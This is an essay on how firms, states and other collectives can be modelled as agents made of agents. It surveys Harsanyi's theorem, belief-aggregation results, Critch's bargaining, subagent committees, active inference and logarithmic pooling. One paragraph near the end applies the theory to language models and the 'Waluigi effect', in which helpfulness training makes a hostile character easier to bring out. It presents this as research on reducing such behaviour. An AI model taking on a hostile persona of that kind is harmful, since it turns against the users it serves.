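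Firms and states overlap in how far they act as one agent. For much of the 1990s, Somalia had borders and a flag but no government that could collect taxes or enforce an agreement across the country. A foreign company that wanted to use a port there had to deal with whoever controlled it, which could change from month to month. A medium-sized shipping firm with a working board, a legal department and twenty years of records would have been far easier to model as one agent. Unlike Somalia, it could also have signed a ten-year contract that others expected it to keep.

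## Why one utility function is a poor model of a collective

A modeller who treats a shipping firm as one agent usually gives it a set of probabilities and a utility function, as economists do for a person. If the directors all believed and wanted the same things, their shared probabilities and utilities could also describe the firm. But most boards disagree about something, and an outsider who deals with both the directors and the firm needs a model that represents both.

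### What a theory of parts and wholes has to do

Kulveit lists requirements for a theory of agents composed of agents. The theory must be scale-free, treating the whole and its parts as the same kind of object, so that it applies unchanged to a captain, a shipping firm and an alliance of firms. That object must represent goals and beliefs. The theory must also be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. For example, a shipping firm that takes route planning away from its captains can coordinate its fleet better, but it leaves each captain with fewer decisions to make. The firm may also hold beliefs that few of its employees share and have goals for those employees, such as making them more loyal.

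Theories in which agents vote and produce a "contract" fail the first requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Suppose three shipping firms vote to form an alliance, and the theory's result is a document that fixes their routes and fees. If a port authority then proposes something the document doesn't cover, the modeller needs to know what the alliance would accept, but the document has no goals and no beliefs about how busy the port will be. The modeller also can't apply the theory to a group of alliances, because the theory takes agents as input and has represented each alliance as a contract. Kulveit sees promise in Scott Garrabrant's formalism, Cartesian frames, but thinks it represents actions better than beliefs or goals.

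Modelling the alliance as an expected utility maximiser works better here. If the alliance has probabilities and a utility function, it is the same kind of object as each firm and each captain, and it can become a member of a larger collective. The difficulty is deriving its probabilities and utilities from those of its members.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard derivation comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with almost no mathematics. It makes four assumptions:

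- Each member ranks gambles as an expected utility maximiser would.
- The group does so too.
- If every member thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the group agrees. If one of them also thinks it is better, the group thinks so too. This is a version of the Pareto condition.
- Everyone gives the same probabilities to the possible results.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

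U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

We can see why from a small case. Suppose Alice and Bob own a firm, and each cares only about their own bonus. They can toss a coin so that both get a bonus on heads and neither does on tails. Or they can toss it so that Alice gets one on heads and Bob gets one on tails. Each has a half chance of a bonus either way, so both are indifferent between the two gambles, and the firm has to be indifferent as well. If we set the firm's utility at zero when nobody gets a bonus, then

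½U(both) = ½U(Alice only) + ½U(Bob only)

Two bonuses are therefore worth exactly the sum of what each is worth alone. The full proof extends this reasoning to all outcomes.

Some critics reject this step because a firm that cared about equality might well prefer the first gamble, which always treats Alice and Bob equally, to the second, which always leaves one of them out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe two ways to allow this preference. One is to apply the Pareto condition only when the outcomes are certain. The other is to give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles can't change which of them is better.

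*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the theorem's assumptions nearly hold, its conclusion nearly holds too, so it isn't enough to object that no real group meets the assumptions exactly. The theorem also avoids Arrow's result about rankings, because it takes into account how strongly people feel. But it doesn't determine the weights, which the members have to settle by bargaining or some other way.

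### Two people who both want cake

Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each of them values every extra cake as much as the last. If Alice gets x cakes, the weighted sum is

w₁x + w₂(10 − x)

Whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight gets all ten cakes. If their weights are equal, every division has the same total utility, so an outsider could get the pair to give everything to Alice by offering them a penny. They could toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a gamble to both of its possible results. The loser would also have good reason to back out.

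Much of this harshness comes from assuming that the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that x cakes are worth √x to whoever gets them. With equal weights, the pair now splits the cakes evenly. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets eight and he gets two.

Even without diminishing returns, the all-or-nothing rule can benefit both people. Suppose the pair has a weekly budget that buys ten cakes for whoever is easier to deliver to that week, or six for the other. Each is the easier one in half of the weeks. If they split the budget equally, each gets five cakes in the weeks when they are easier to deliver to and three in the other weeks, an average of four. If they spend it all on the easier delivery, each gets ten or none, an average of five, so two people who valued every cake equally would both choose this rule.

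A more serious problem is that Alice and Bob may lie. Suppose they have equal weights and both value x cakes at √x, but Bob claims to value them at 2√x. Maximising the weighted sum then gives him eight cakes instead of five. Doubling all of Bob's utilities would change none of the choices he makes on his own, so nobody could expose the lie by watching those choices. The pair could require both scales to run from 0 for no cakes to 1 for all ten. But Bob could then claim that anything less than eight cakes is worthless to him and that eight are as good as ten, and the total would again be highest with eight for Bob and two for Alice.

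The payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism would remove the incentive to lie, but the members would have to agree to make them. A simpler solution is for one person to cut and the other to choose. Each can then get at least half by their own valuation, whatever the other claims. But "I cut, you choose" is a procedure with no goals or beliefs of its own, so it has the same fault as the contract.

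### When members agree for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members agree about probabilities. In practice they often disagree, and may even support the same act because they expect opposite results. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some want the state to be more open to the wider world and others want it to be isolated, and each group expects independence to bring about what it wants.

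Suppose two parties with these views govern the state together. Staying is worth 0 to both. If the state leaves, the result each party wants is worth 1 to it, and the opposite result is worth −5. Each party is 90 per cent sure that leaving would bring the result it wants, so both expect

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

and both want to leave. But one party will be right and the other wrong, so the sum of their utilities will be 1 − 5 = −4 whichever way things turn out. If the state maximises this sum, it will stay, whatever probabilities it uses. With unequal weights, it will leave only if one party has more than five sixths of the total weight, and if it also thinks that party's forecast is more than five sixths likely to be right. To act on a wish that both parties share, the state has to become little more than a copy of one of them.

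*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a group can meet four conditions only by copying one member's beliefs. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. It must adopt any belief that all its members share, and it must never choose an act when all its members prefer another.

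In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin reached similar conclusions using standard decision theory with subjective probabilities. If the members' beliefs and values are varied enough, weak versions of the Pareto condition make one member a dictator over the group's beliefs or its values. A strong version makes a rational group impossible unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

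Economists who want to judge what is good for a group can avoid this problem by applying the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) defend this restriction in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. They argue that society need not endorse the agreement, since it exists only because the gentlemen's beliefs contradict each other. Under the restriction, a group can again be rational, with utilities and probabilities that are both weighted sums of its members'.

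This is reasonable for someone advising the gentlemen, but it doesn't help predict what they will do. They will probably fight. Likewise, a state whose governing parties both want to leave a union will probably leave, but a forecaster who gave the state the average of its parties' beliefs and values would predict that it stays. The forecaster would also fail to anticipate the quarrel when one party discovers that it has helped bring about what it most feared.

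Averaging beliefs causes another problem when new information arrives. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman may have a better weapon. Suppose the pair averages its members' utilities and probabilities. If we update the averaged probabilities on the news that he has no such weapon, a duel has an expected utility of about 0.08, against 0 for not fighting, so the pair should plan to fight if it learns this. But if each gentleman updates his own beliefs before the pair averages them, the duel's expected utility is −0.19. The pair would therefore plan to fight if it got this news, then decide against fighting when the news arrived.

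Dietrich proves that, given a mild Pareto condition and continuity, only one family of rules avoids such reversals. These rules add up the members' utilities but multiply their probabilities. A group can therefore be fully rational, but it still overrules its members. Before the news about the weapon, it too refuses a duel that both gentlemen want.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicted well

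Members of a collective who disagree about the future can do better by betting than by averaging their beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

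A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. It splits the cake if both weights are between one third and two thirds of the total, and if either weight is above two thirds, that person gets everything whatever the colour. To make both of them as well off as they can be by their own lights, the robot has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. Before the cake arrives, the part of the plan that deals with a red cake is worth

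0.9w₁ × (Alice's utility) + 0.1w₂ × (Bob's utility)

With equal starting weights, the robot should therefore act as if Alice counted nine times as much as Bob once it sees a red cake. Critch proves this for any sequence of observations. After each one, a member's weight changes in proportion to the probability that the member had given it:

new weight of member i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(what happened)

Suppose two partners in a farm start with equal weights. One forecasts rain with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. If they make the same forecasts the next day, rain changes the ratio to 16 to 1, while a dry day returns it to 1 to 1. If one partner had said that rain was impossible, the first rainy day would have reduced that partner's weight to zero permanently.

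When the members agree about probabilities, the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. When they disagree, a weighted sum with fixed weights still describes an efficient plan as a whole, provided that the modeller uses each member's own probabilities to calculate the plan's value to that member. But this sum doesn't describe the choices the group makes as events unfold. For example, an observer who saw the robot give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob might conclude that its values depended on the colour of the cake.

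The robot does count as a single expected utility maximiser if we let its beliefs and goals mix. Critch shows that it behaves like an agent unsure about one invented fact. Either the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is what matters, or the world works as Bob thinks and his utility is what matters. Each observation is then evidence about both how the world works and what to pursue. Such an agent is coherent, but it is very different from the simple firm in an economics textbook, whose beliefs can change while its goals stay the same.

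*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that the result matters for contracts, treaties and joint ventures. Some business deals already have this form. When the buyer and seller of a company disagree about its future profits, they sometimes agree that the buyer will pay extra if profits reach a target. The seller thinks the extra payment is likely, while the buyer doesn't expect to make it.

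The bargain is efficient only according to the members' own beliefs. An outsider who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each person 15, when a split would have given each 20. Like the duel, the bet appeals to both sides only because their beliefs contradict each other. Critch's proof also assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen the cake being iced, Alice would do better to ask him than to bet against him.

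The theorem also doesn't specify the starting weights or give the members a reason to report their beliefs honestly. In Critch's set-up, a machine carries out the plan whatever happens, but people can leave. If two parties in a coalition government agreed to shift power towards the better forecaster, the party that lost most of its weight might bring the government down. So a modeller should expect such shifts mainly where a court or another authority can enforce the bargain.

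### Committees whose members can each say no

A utility function assigns a number to every option, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Some committees have preferences that don't fit this pattern. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a pizza committee with two members who must both agree to any change. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but it would swap either for a pizza with both toppings.

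The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it ranks neither pepperoni nor mushroom above the other and doesn't rank them equally. An indifferent agent would accept a penny to swap one for the other, but someone on this committee would veto the swap however often an outsider offered it.

Only some agents without a utility function can be exploited, although the claim is often made about all of them. The office committee whose preferences ran in a circle can be, because it might pay a small fee for each switch of city and end up back where it started. The pizza committee accepts a trade only if no member ends up worse off, so no series of trades can bring it back to the same pizza with less money. Wentworth also argues that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options could belong to a committee of this kind with enough members.

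Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If the council has imposed sanctions with no end date, one permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing a resolution to lift them. If there were no sanctions, another member could veto a resolution to impose them. Neither outcome shows whether the council favours sanctions, because each depends on what was already in place.

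A market's choices similarly depend on its past. Ann the coffee grower and Ben the dairy farmer together wanted a different amount of coffee when a change in prices made one of them richer. Wentworth points out that two markets with the same prices can make different choices because different traders hold the wealth. The traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions.

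### Would the members sign away their vetoes?

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), withdrew part of this argument, crediting a colleague named Nate with the objection. They accept that a committee of vetoes can avoid certain losses, but argue that it misses gains its members could secure by contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

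| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function can represent the pair's preferences. If having no shared preference between two toppings meant valuing them equally, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, but both John and David prefer pepperoni.

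Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and then gets one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes in place, they keep what they have, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both agree beforehand not to veto, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2.5 and 2. Each gives up a veto and gains 0.5 in expectation.

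The contract needs adjusting when the two offers aren't equally likely. Suppose the pair starts with anchovy three times in four. Dropping both vetoes would now lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would too often exchange his anchovy for pepperoni. He could instead agree to a draw in which he drops his veto with probability one third. The pair then still ends up with anchovy three times in four, but otherwise gets pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Whichever way the draw goes, a utility function fits the pair's preferences afterwards.

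Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members with vetoes have a reason to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser. By the same reasoning, they argue that if no single utility function describes a market, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts that would secure those gains.

Their argument has limits, some of which they point out. If John and David disagree about which offers will come, they may not find probabilities that suit both of them. They could bet on the offers instead, but then their relative weights may shift as Critch describes. Bargaining can also break down. Oddly, the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider a trade.

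This last point weakens the conclusion considerably. Suppose John knows that pepperoni will be offered after anchovy, and trusts David to accept it. He can then accept the anchovy as a step towards the pepperoni. The pair gets the gain without deciding whether anchovy is better or worse than mushroom in general. So the loss in the example comes from using vetoes without looking ahead, and members can correct that without completing their preferences.

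Trust is harder to establish when the first step can't be undone. Two rival states might both gain if one gave up a disputed island and the other later opened its markets, but the first has little reason to begin if nobody can make the second keep its promise. Writing and enforcing contracts also costs money, and even a mutually beneficial deal can fail when each side hides the worst terms it would accept. Two departments of one firm can take a dispute to their chief executive, so they are more likely than two states to give up their vetoes.

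If the members keep their vetoes, a modeller can still use utility functions, but needs more than one. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend Harsanyi's theorem to members and groups whose preferences are incomplete. They represent each member and the group by a set of utility functions, and combine the members' sets with a generalised weighted sum. Because people and groups are represented in the same way, this meets Kulveit's first requirement without forcing the group to rank every pair of options.

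### What a single total hides

Even where all of Harsanyi's assumptions hold, a weighted sum is a poor model of conflict between levels. Suppose two directors of the shipping firm have equal weights. One plan is worth 1 to each director, and another is worth 6 to the first and −4 to the second. Both plans total 2, so a single utility function ranks them equally. But the total doesn't show that the second director has good reason to delay the second plan, leak it to a newspaper or resign over it.

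The total also can't show when a firm gains agency by taking it from its members. Suppose the firm takes route planning away from its captains and raises their pay enough to make up for it. Every captain's utility stays the same, and the firm's profits rise. But if the head office loses contact with its ships in a storm, captains who have not planned a route for five years may cope much worse than they would have when they planned one every week. To predict this, the modeller needs to know who can still make which decisions, as well as how satisfied everyone is.

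A single utility function still models some of the firm's behaviour well. If one person owns the firm, or if its directors have similar forecasts and stakes, it will probably price its freight much as one profit-maximiser would. A board divided over a ten-year contract with a port needs a more detailed model. The modeller should find out which directors expect trade through the port to fall, whether any of them can block the contract, and how much influence they will lose if trade grows.

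## Theories in which agents are made of agents

Kulveit requires the whole and its parts to be the same type of object. A list of the directors' forecasts, vetoes and influence describes a divided shipping board well, but it fails this requirement because the list isn't an agent. The idea of building agents from agents is older than Kulveit's requirement and began as a way to describe a single person.

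### Minsky's society of mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes that have no minds of their own. He called these processes agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder only switches other agents on and off. One finds a place for the tower, one adds blocks, and one decides when the tower is high enough. Adding a block requires other agents to find it, pick it up and put it down.

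Minsky's agents also compete. Wrecker tries to knock the tower over, and both Wrecker and Builder work for an agent in charge of play. If they conflict for too long, play weakens relative to rivals such as hunger, and the child goes to find something to eat. Similarly, a ministry might lose its budget while its departments argue over how to spend it.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, takes up this idea in *ricraz's shortform*, a page of brief online posts. He is interested in subagents that consist of simpler subagents or rules of thumb and become more goal-directed at higher levels. That suits a graded view of agency. But Minsky gave no formula for combining the agents, so nobody can predict what Play will do from the goals of Builder and Wrecker. His simplest agents also lack goals and representations, so the one that puts down a block is more like the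 kitchen trapdoor than the robot.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are more precise than Minsky's account. A frame consists of a set of actions the agent can take, a set of ways the rest of the world could be, and a table that gives the outcome of each combination.

Suppose a ship arrives on time only if the captain takes the short route and the engineer runs the engines at full power. In the captain's frame, the engineer's choice is part of the surroundings. The captain can ensure that the ship is late by taking the long route, but can't ensure that it is on time. In the crew's frame, each act combines the captain's choice with the engineer's, so the crew can ensure either result. The crew and the captain are the same type of object, and Garrabrant defines precisely when one frame is a subagent of another.

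But a frame contains no goals or beliefs, so it can show that the engineer is able to delay the ship but not whether the engineer has any reason to.

### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, does represent goals. It describes an agent as a system that keeps its surprise low. The agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict what it will observe. When an observation doesn't fit, the agent can change its beliefs or act so that later observations fit better. Some of its expectations are usually fixed, so the agent has to act to make them come true, and these serve as its goals.

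Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, give the standard formula for choosing a plan. With the signs reversed, so that higher is better, it is

score = expected information gain + E[log C(observation)]

Here C is the fixed expectation, E is an average over the plan's possible outcomes, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose an office worker's C assigns probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Going to the canteen leads to food with probability 0.8, and staying at the desk with probability 0.3. If neither plan would teach the worker anything, the canteen scores 0.8 log 0.9 + 0.2 log 0.1 = −0.54 and the desk scores −1.64, so the worker goes to the canteen. An expected utility maximiser with utility log C would do the same.

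The theory applies to anything with a Markov blanket, which is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. An observer who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. A cell has a blanket, and so might an organ, a person and a group, each nested in the next. In principle, a group can therefore be an agent in the same sense as its members. A real firm's blanket would be hard to identify, because the outside world also influences its staff when they read newspapers and talk to their families.

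Waade and colleagues simulated a group of agents to see how the group's apparent goals and habits relate to those of its members. Between 4 and 100 agents chose repeatedly among three slot machines. One machine gave the preferred result with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.2. Each member voted, and another agent picked a machine at random, with probabilities proportional to the votes. The researchers then fitted a single-agent model to the group's choices and estimated how reliably the modelled agent picked its best option.

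When all the members were identical, the group was exactly as reliable as each of them. When they differed in reliability, the group's reliability was near their average. If the group always chose the machine with the most votes, it was far more reliable than its members, and larger groups were more reliable still. But when members wanted different results, the group's choices looked much more random, so an observer who saw only those choices could mistake disagreement for indecision.

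Waade and colleagues set up the group's boundary by hand and chose a task for which they already had a suitable model. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, had to construct the group's model. The members are simulated fish that prefer shade. Each fish swims more slowly in darker water and otherwise responds to its neighbours, and none estimates which direction is darker. But if the fish on the left are slower than those on the right, the water is probably darker on the left. Heins wrote a model in which the school infers the direction of the shade from these differences in speed.

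Heins scored the inferred direction against the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The score was 0.97 for schools of 64 fish but only 0.54 for schools of 256, which cover so much water that the true direction varies from one part of the school to another. The model was also overconfident. In groups of 128, the squared errors of its local estimates were about three times as large as it implied. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced its accuracy to almost nothing, so the information came from which fish were slow.

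This school as a whole has something like a belief, which none of its members holds. The simulated fish make no inferences at all, which fits poorly with a theory in which agents consist of agents at every level. Other work designs the levels to be alike. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) places agents under a manager that receives their predictions and actions. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues that a team of robot footballers could count as one active inference agent under suitable conditions, but offers no comparison with other methods.

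Ngo objects that active inference treats one level differently from the rest. Separate agents can bluff, bargain and make threats, but the parts of a single agent only combine their predictions, each weighted by its confidence. Suppose a sales department forecasts 100 orders and a factory forecasts 60. If both are equally confident, the combined forecast is 80. If the sales department claims to be three times as sure as the factory, the forecast rises to 90. Cyert and March expected departments to bias their reports in this way, but active inference has no established account of this behaviour inside one agent.

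Some researchers also doubt whether the theory captures agency at all. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists three conditions from earlier work. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own acts, and have norms that it can meet or fail to meet. The paper cites an analysis by Baltieri and Suzuki in which the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, doesn't meet all three.

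### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat an agent's predictions as expressions of its goals. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and its acts as random draws from that distribution. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to stroking one. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. This matches the training of language models, which rewards them for giving a high log probability to real text.

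A group's distribution P is the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The β's are weights that add up to 1, and Z makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the members' utilities with these weights and turning the result back into probabilities gives the same formula. The pool therefore closely resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum, except that the group still acts at random instead of always picking the best outcome. A linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, which amounts to drawing one member by lot and letting that member decide.

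Suppose two shipping firms, Delta and Fjord, form an alliance that can keep its existing route, open a northern one or open a southern one. The firms have equal weights, and both mostly favour the existing route. Delta has some interest in the south and almost none in the north, and the reverse is true of Fjord.

| | Existing route | Northern route | Southern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta alone | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
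| Fjord alone | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Linear pool | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The logarithmic pool all but drops the two new routes because each has a firm strongly against it. To see whether a member gains, Lee and colleagues calculate its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = (average of log Pᵢ when the group acts) − (average of log Pᵢ when member i acts alone)

Delta's average is −0.618 alone and −0.531 in the pool, so its gap is about 0.087, and by symmetry so is Fjord's. The new route each firm likes becomes less likely, but the existing route, which both prefer, becomes much more likely. In the linear pool, each firm's average would fall to −1.467, because 15 per cent of the time the alliance would open the route that firm dislikes.

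Lee and colleagues prove that no linear pool can make some members better off without making any worse off. Their formula for the gap shows why:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's own and is never negative. So a member gains only if the group's entropy is lower than the member's by more than the KL term. For Delta in the logarithmic pool, the three terms are about 0.62, 0.22 and 0.31. A linear pool is a weighted average of the members' distributions, and its entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs, so the weighted sum of the members' gaps can't be more than zero.

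When there are only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both gain from a logarithmic pool either. Suppose Delta would keep the existing route with probability 0.6 and Fjord with probability 0.8, and the only alternative is to close it. With equal weights, the pooled probability of keeping it is 0.71. Delta gains 0.045, because the alliance is more likely than Delta alone to do what Delta prefers, but Fjord loses 0.125. The pooled probability falls between the two members' probabilities, so it can't be further from 0.5 than both, and if the members prefer opposite outcomes, both lose.

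Lee and colleagues show that, with three or more outcomes, a group of any size can have distributions that let everyone gain, whatever the weights, as long as nobody has all the weight. Their construction resembles the alliance in that everybody favours one outcome and each member has a private second choice that the others find very unlikely. But some members are incompatible, meaning that no positive weights make them all better off.

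### What happens when the members have members

The logarithmic pool meets one important requirement for a scale-free theory. The group's distribution doesn't change if we replace a member with several subagents that pool to the same distribution and divide the member's weight among them in the right proportions. A modeller can therefore describe an alliance as a pool of firms or as a pool of their departments and get the same predictions.

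Gains at one level don't necessarily carry over to the next, however. Suppose Delta is an equal pool of two departments. One favours the southern route, with probabilities of about 0.189, 0.003 and 0.808 for the existing, northern and southern routes. The other strongly favours the existing route, with 0.959, 0.0001 and 0.041. Delta gains from the alliance, but both departments lose. The southern department's average falls from −0.50 to −1.73, and the other's from −0.17 to −0.32. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general, which makes the theory more useful than a single total for studying conflict between levels.

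Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the pool of any number of different subagents. This makes subagents as easy to invent as empty goals, so finding a set of departments whose pool matches Delta's behaviour is no evidence that Delta has those departments. They accept that the parts in their theorems need not match anything identifiable inside a real system.

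The theory's main application is to language models. Training a model to be helpful sometimes makes it easier to bring out a hostile character. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous opposite of the friendly Luigi in Nintendo's games. In the theory, if training gives more weight to a friendly component while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, an opposed component must gain weight to balance the change, unless another friendly one loses weight. For small changes, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it provably reduces bad outcomes in the theory more than strengthening the friendly one alone.

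### Is a better score a gain?

Delta's score of −0.531 in the alliance is better than its score when it acts at random on its own. But if Delta acted alone and always kept the existing route, it would score log 0.7, or −0.357, which is better than either. This is impossible in the model, where Delta by definition keeps the route 70 per cent of the time. A real firm that could choose its favourite option would have no reason to join an alliance to get it more often.

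The score can also fail to reflect what Delta wants. Delta might use the southern route about three times in ten to keep its crews in practice. It would then see the alliance's near-certain choice of the existing route as a loss, even though Delta's score rises.

If the probabilities are forecasts, the idea of a gain makes even less sense. If two people each give fine weather a probability of 0.7, forming a more confident joint forecast doesn't improve the weather. A captain can also be 90 per cent sure of a storm without wanting one. Active inference can keep beliefs about the world separate from the fixed expectations that act as goals, but these theorems use one distribution for both.

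The pool also gives members a reason to lie. If Delta reported a probability of one in a million for the northern route instead of one in a thousand, and added the difference to the southern route, the alliance would almost never go north. Delta's true score would rise from −0.531 to −0.382. In this theory, members can want different things, but none of them acts strategically.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

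Ngo's wider project, coalitional agency, tries to model that strategic behaviour within the agent. An early version, *Coalitional agency*, treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. They bargain with a further goal, which is to make the whole set of goals more systematic. Outside pressures affect each subagent's bargaining position. A childhood goal can keep some influence over an adult because it secured that influence early. Companies and countries can work in a similar way. The United States began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

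Ngo later proposed how such a coalition might make decisions. Its beliefs would come from a prediction market, in which members trade shares that pay 1 if an event happens. If the price is 0.6, the coalition gives the event a probability of 0.6. A member who thinks the probability is 0.8 expects to make 0.2 on each share, but one who only pretends to think so can expect to lose money. Members who forecast well grow richer and so have more influence on later prices.

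The coalition would choose its actions by auction. Members would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect whatever reward it earned, so a member who expected a reward of 10 would have no reason to bid more than 10. Ngo doesn't use the prediction market to choose actions because a forecaster can profit from getting one detail right, whereas a plan needs someone in control of every part.

For values, Ngo proposes voting rather than betting, since no later event can show whose values were correct. One candidate is the random ballot, which picks one vote at random and follows it. Suppose two members have equal votes and different favourite options. Each favourite is worth 1 to its supporter and 0 to the other member, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If they vote for their favourites, each gets 0.5 on average, so both would do better by agreeing to vote for the compromise. But a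 member who broke the agreement while the other kept it would get 0.85 on average, so the agreement needs trust or enforcement. Ngo also notes that members could start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often settle on a procedure like this one. The coalition would then have beliefs, given by the market's prices, and goals, given by the results of its votes. Unlike a contract, it could join a larger coalition.

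So far this is mostly a hope, because no theorem yet shows that markets, auctions and votes would work together, or that bargaining members would choose them. Critch proved that efficient bargains shift influence towards members who predicted well, and Ngo reads this as a sign that bargaining leads to something like a prediction market. Garrabrant and colleagues showed in 2016 that a certain kind of market in mathematical statements converges to consistent probabilities. The theorems about logarithmic pools concern a rule without trades, bids or votes, so they don't directly support a procedure that uses them. Ngo calls the work tentative and agrees with critics that it needs much more mathematics.

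The early version also raises the practical worry that consulting every member about every decision could make a coalition decay faster. The economist Robin Hanson has written that organisations decay as the boundaries between their parts break down. Clear limits on what each member decides might help, but members may not trust whoever redraws those limits.

### Would an ideal reasoner need subagents?

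One critic of Ngo objects that agents can't all consist of agents, because the division would never end. A simple chess program plays well without any subagents by searching through possible moves and scoring positions by a fixed rule. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, has one set of beliefs and one reward to maximise. A practical approximation of AIXI learned several simple games from scratch.

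The critic also describes the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some keep it afloat, some sting and some digest. They cooperate so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour without knowing about the individual organisms. The critic expects the parts of any highly capable agent to end up like this, working as components of one machine rather than negotiating with each other.

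Ngo replies that coalitions and ideal reasoners become alike only at the limit of perfect planning. Stockfish, a chess program, can safely play a move that breaks every rule of thumb because it has calculated so far ahead. Agents that can't calculate that far ahead in the real world benefit from having parts that think in different terms. If a planning department produces a clever scheme, it helps to have someone who can't find the flaw but has seen similar schemes fail. Ngo also allows the division of an agent into subagents to end at very simple ones. One might have the job of picking up a cup, with a utility of 1 for succeeding in the next second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over.

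The two disagree mainly about minds and machines whose parts nobody has identified. Firms and states certainly contain agents, so the question for them is whether the members still affect what the whole does. That is an empirical question for each organisation, and a causal abstraction is one way to answer it. A well-run ferry company may be close to the man o' war for questions about next week's timetable, but not during a strike.

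### How much freedom the lower levels need

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) studies where in a system adaptation takes place. Delegating adaptation involves more than sharing out work or resources. For example, food stamps and a basic income might give people the same amount, but food stamps leave them fewer decisions to make.

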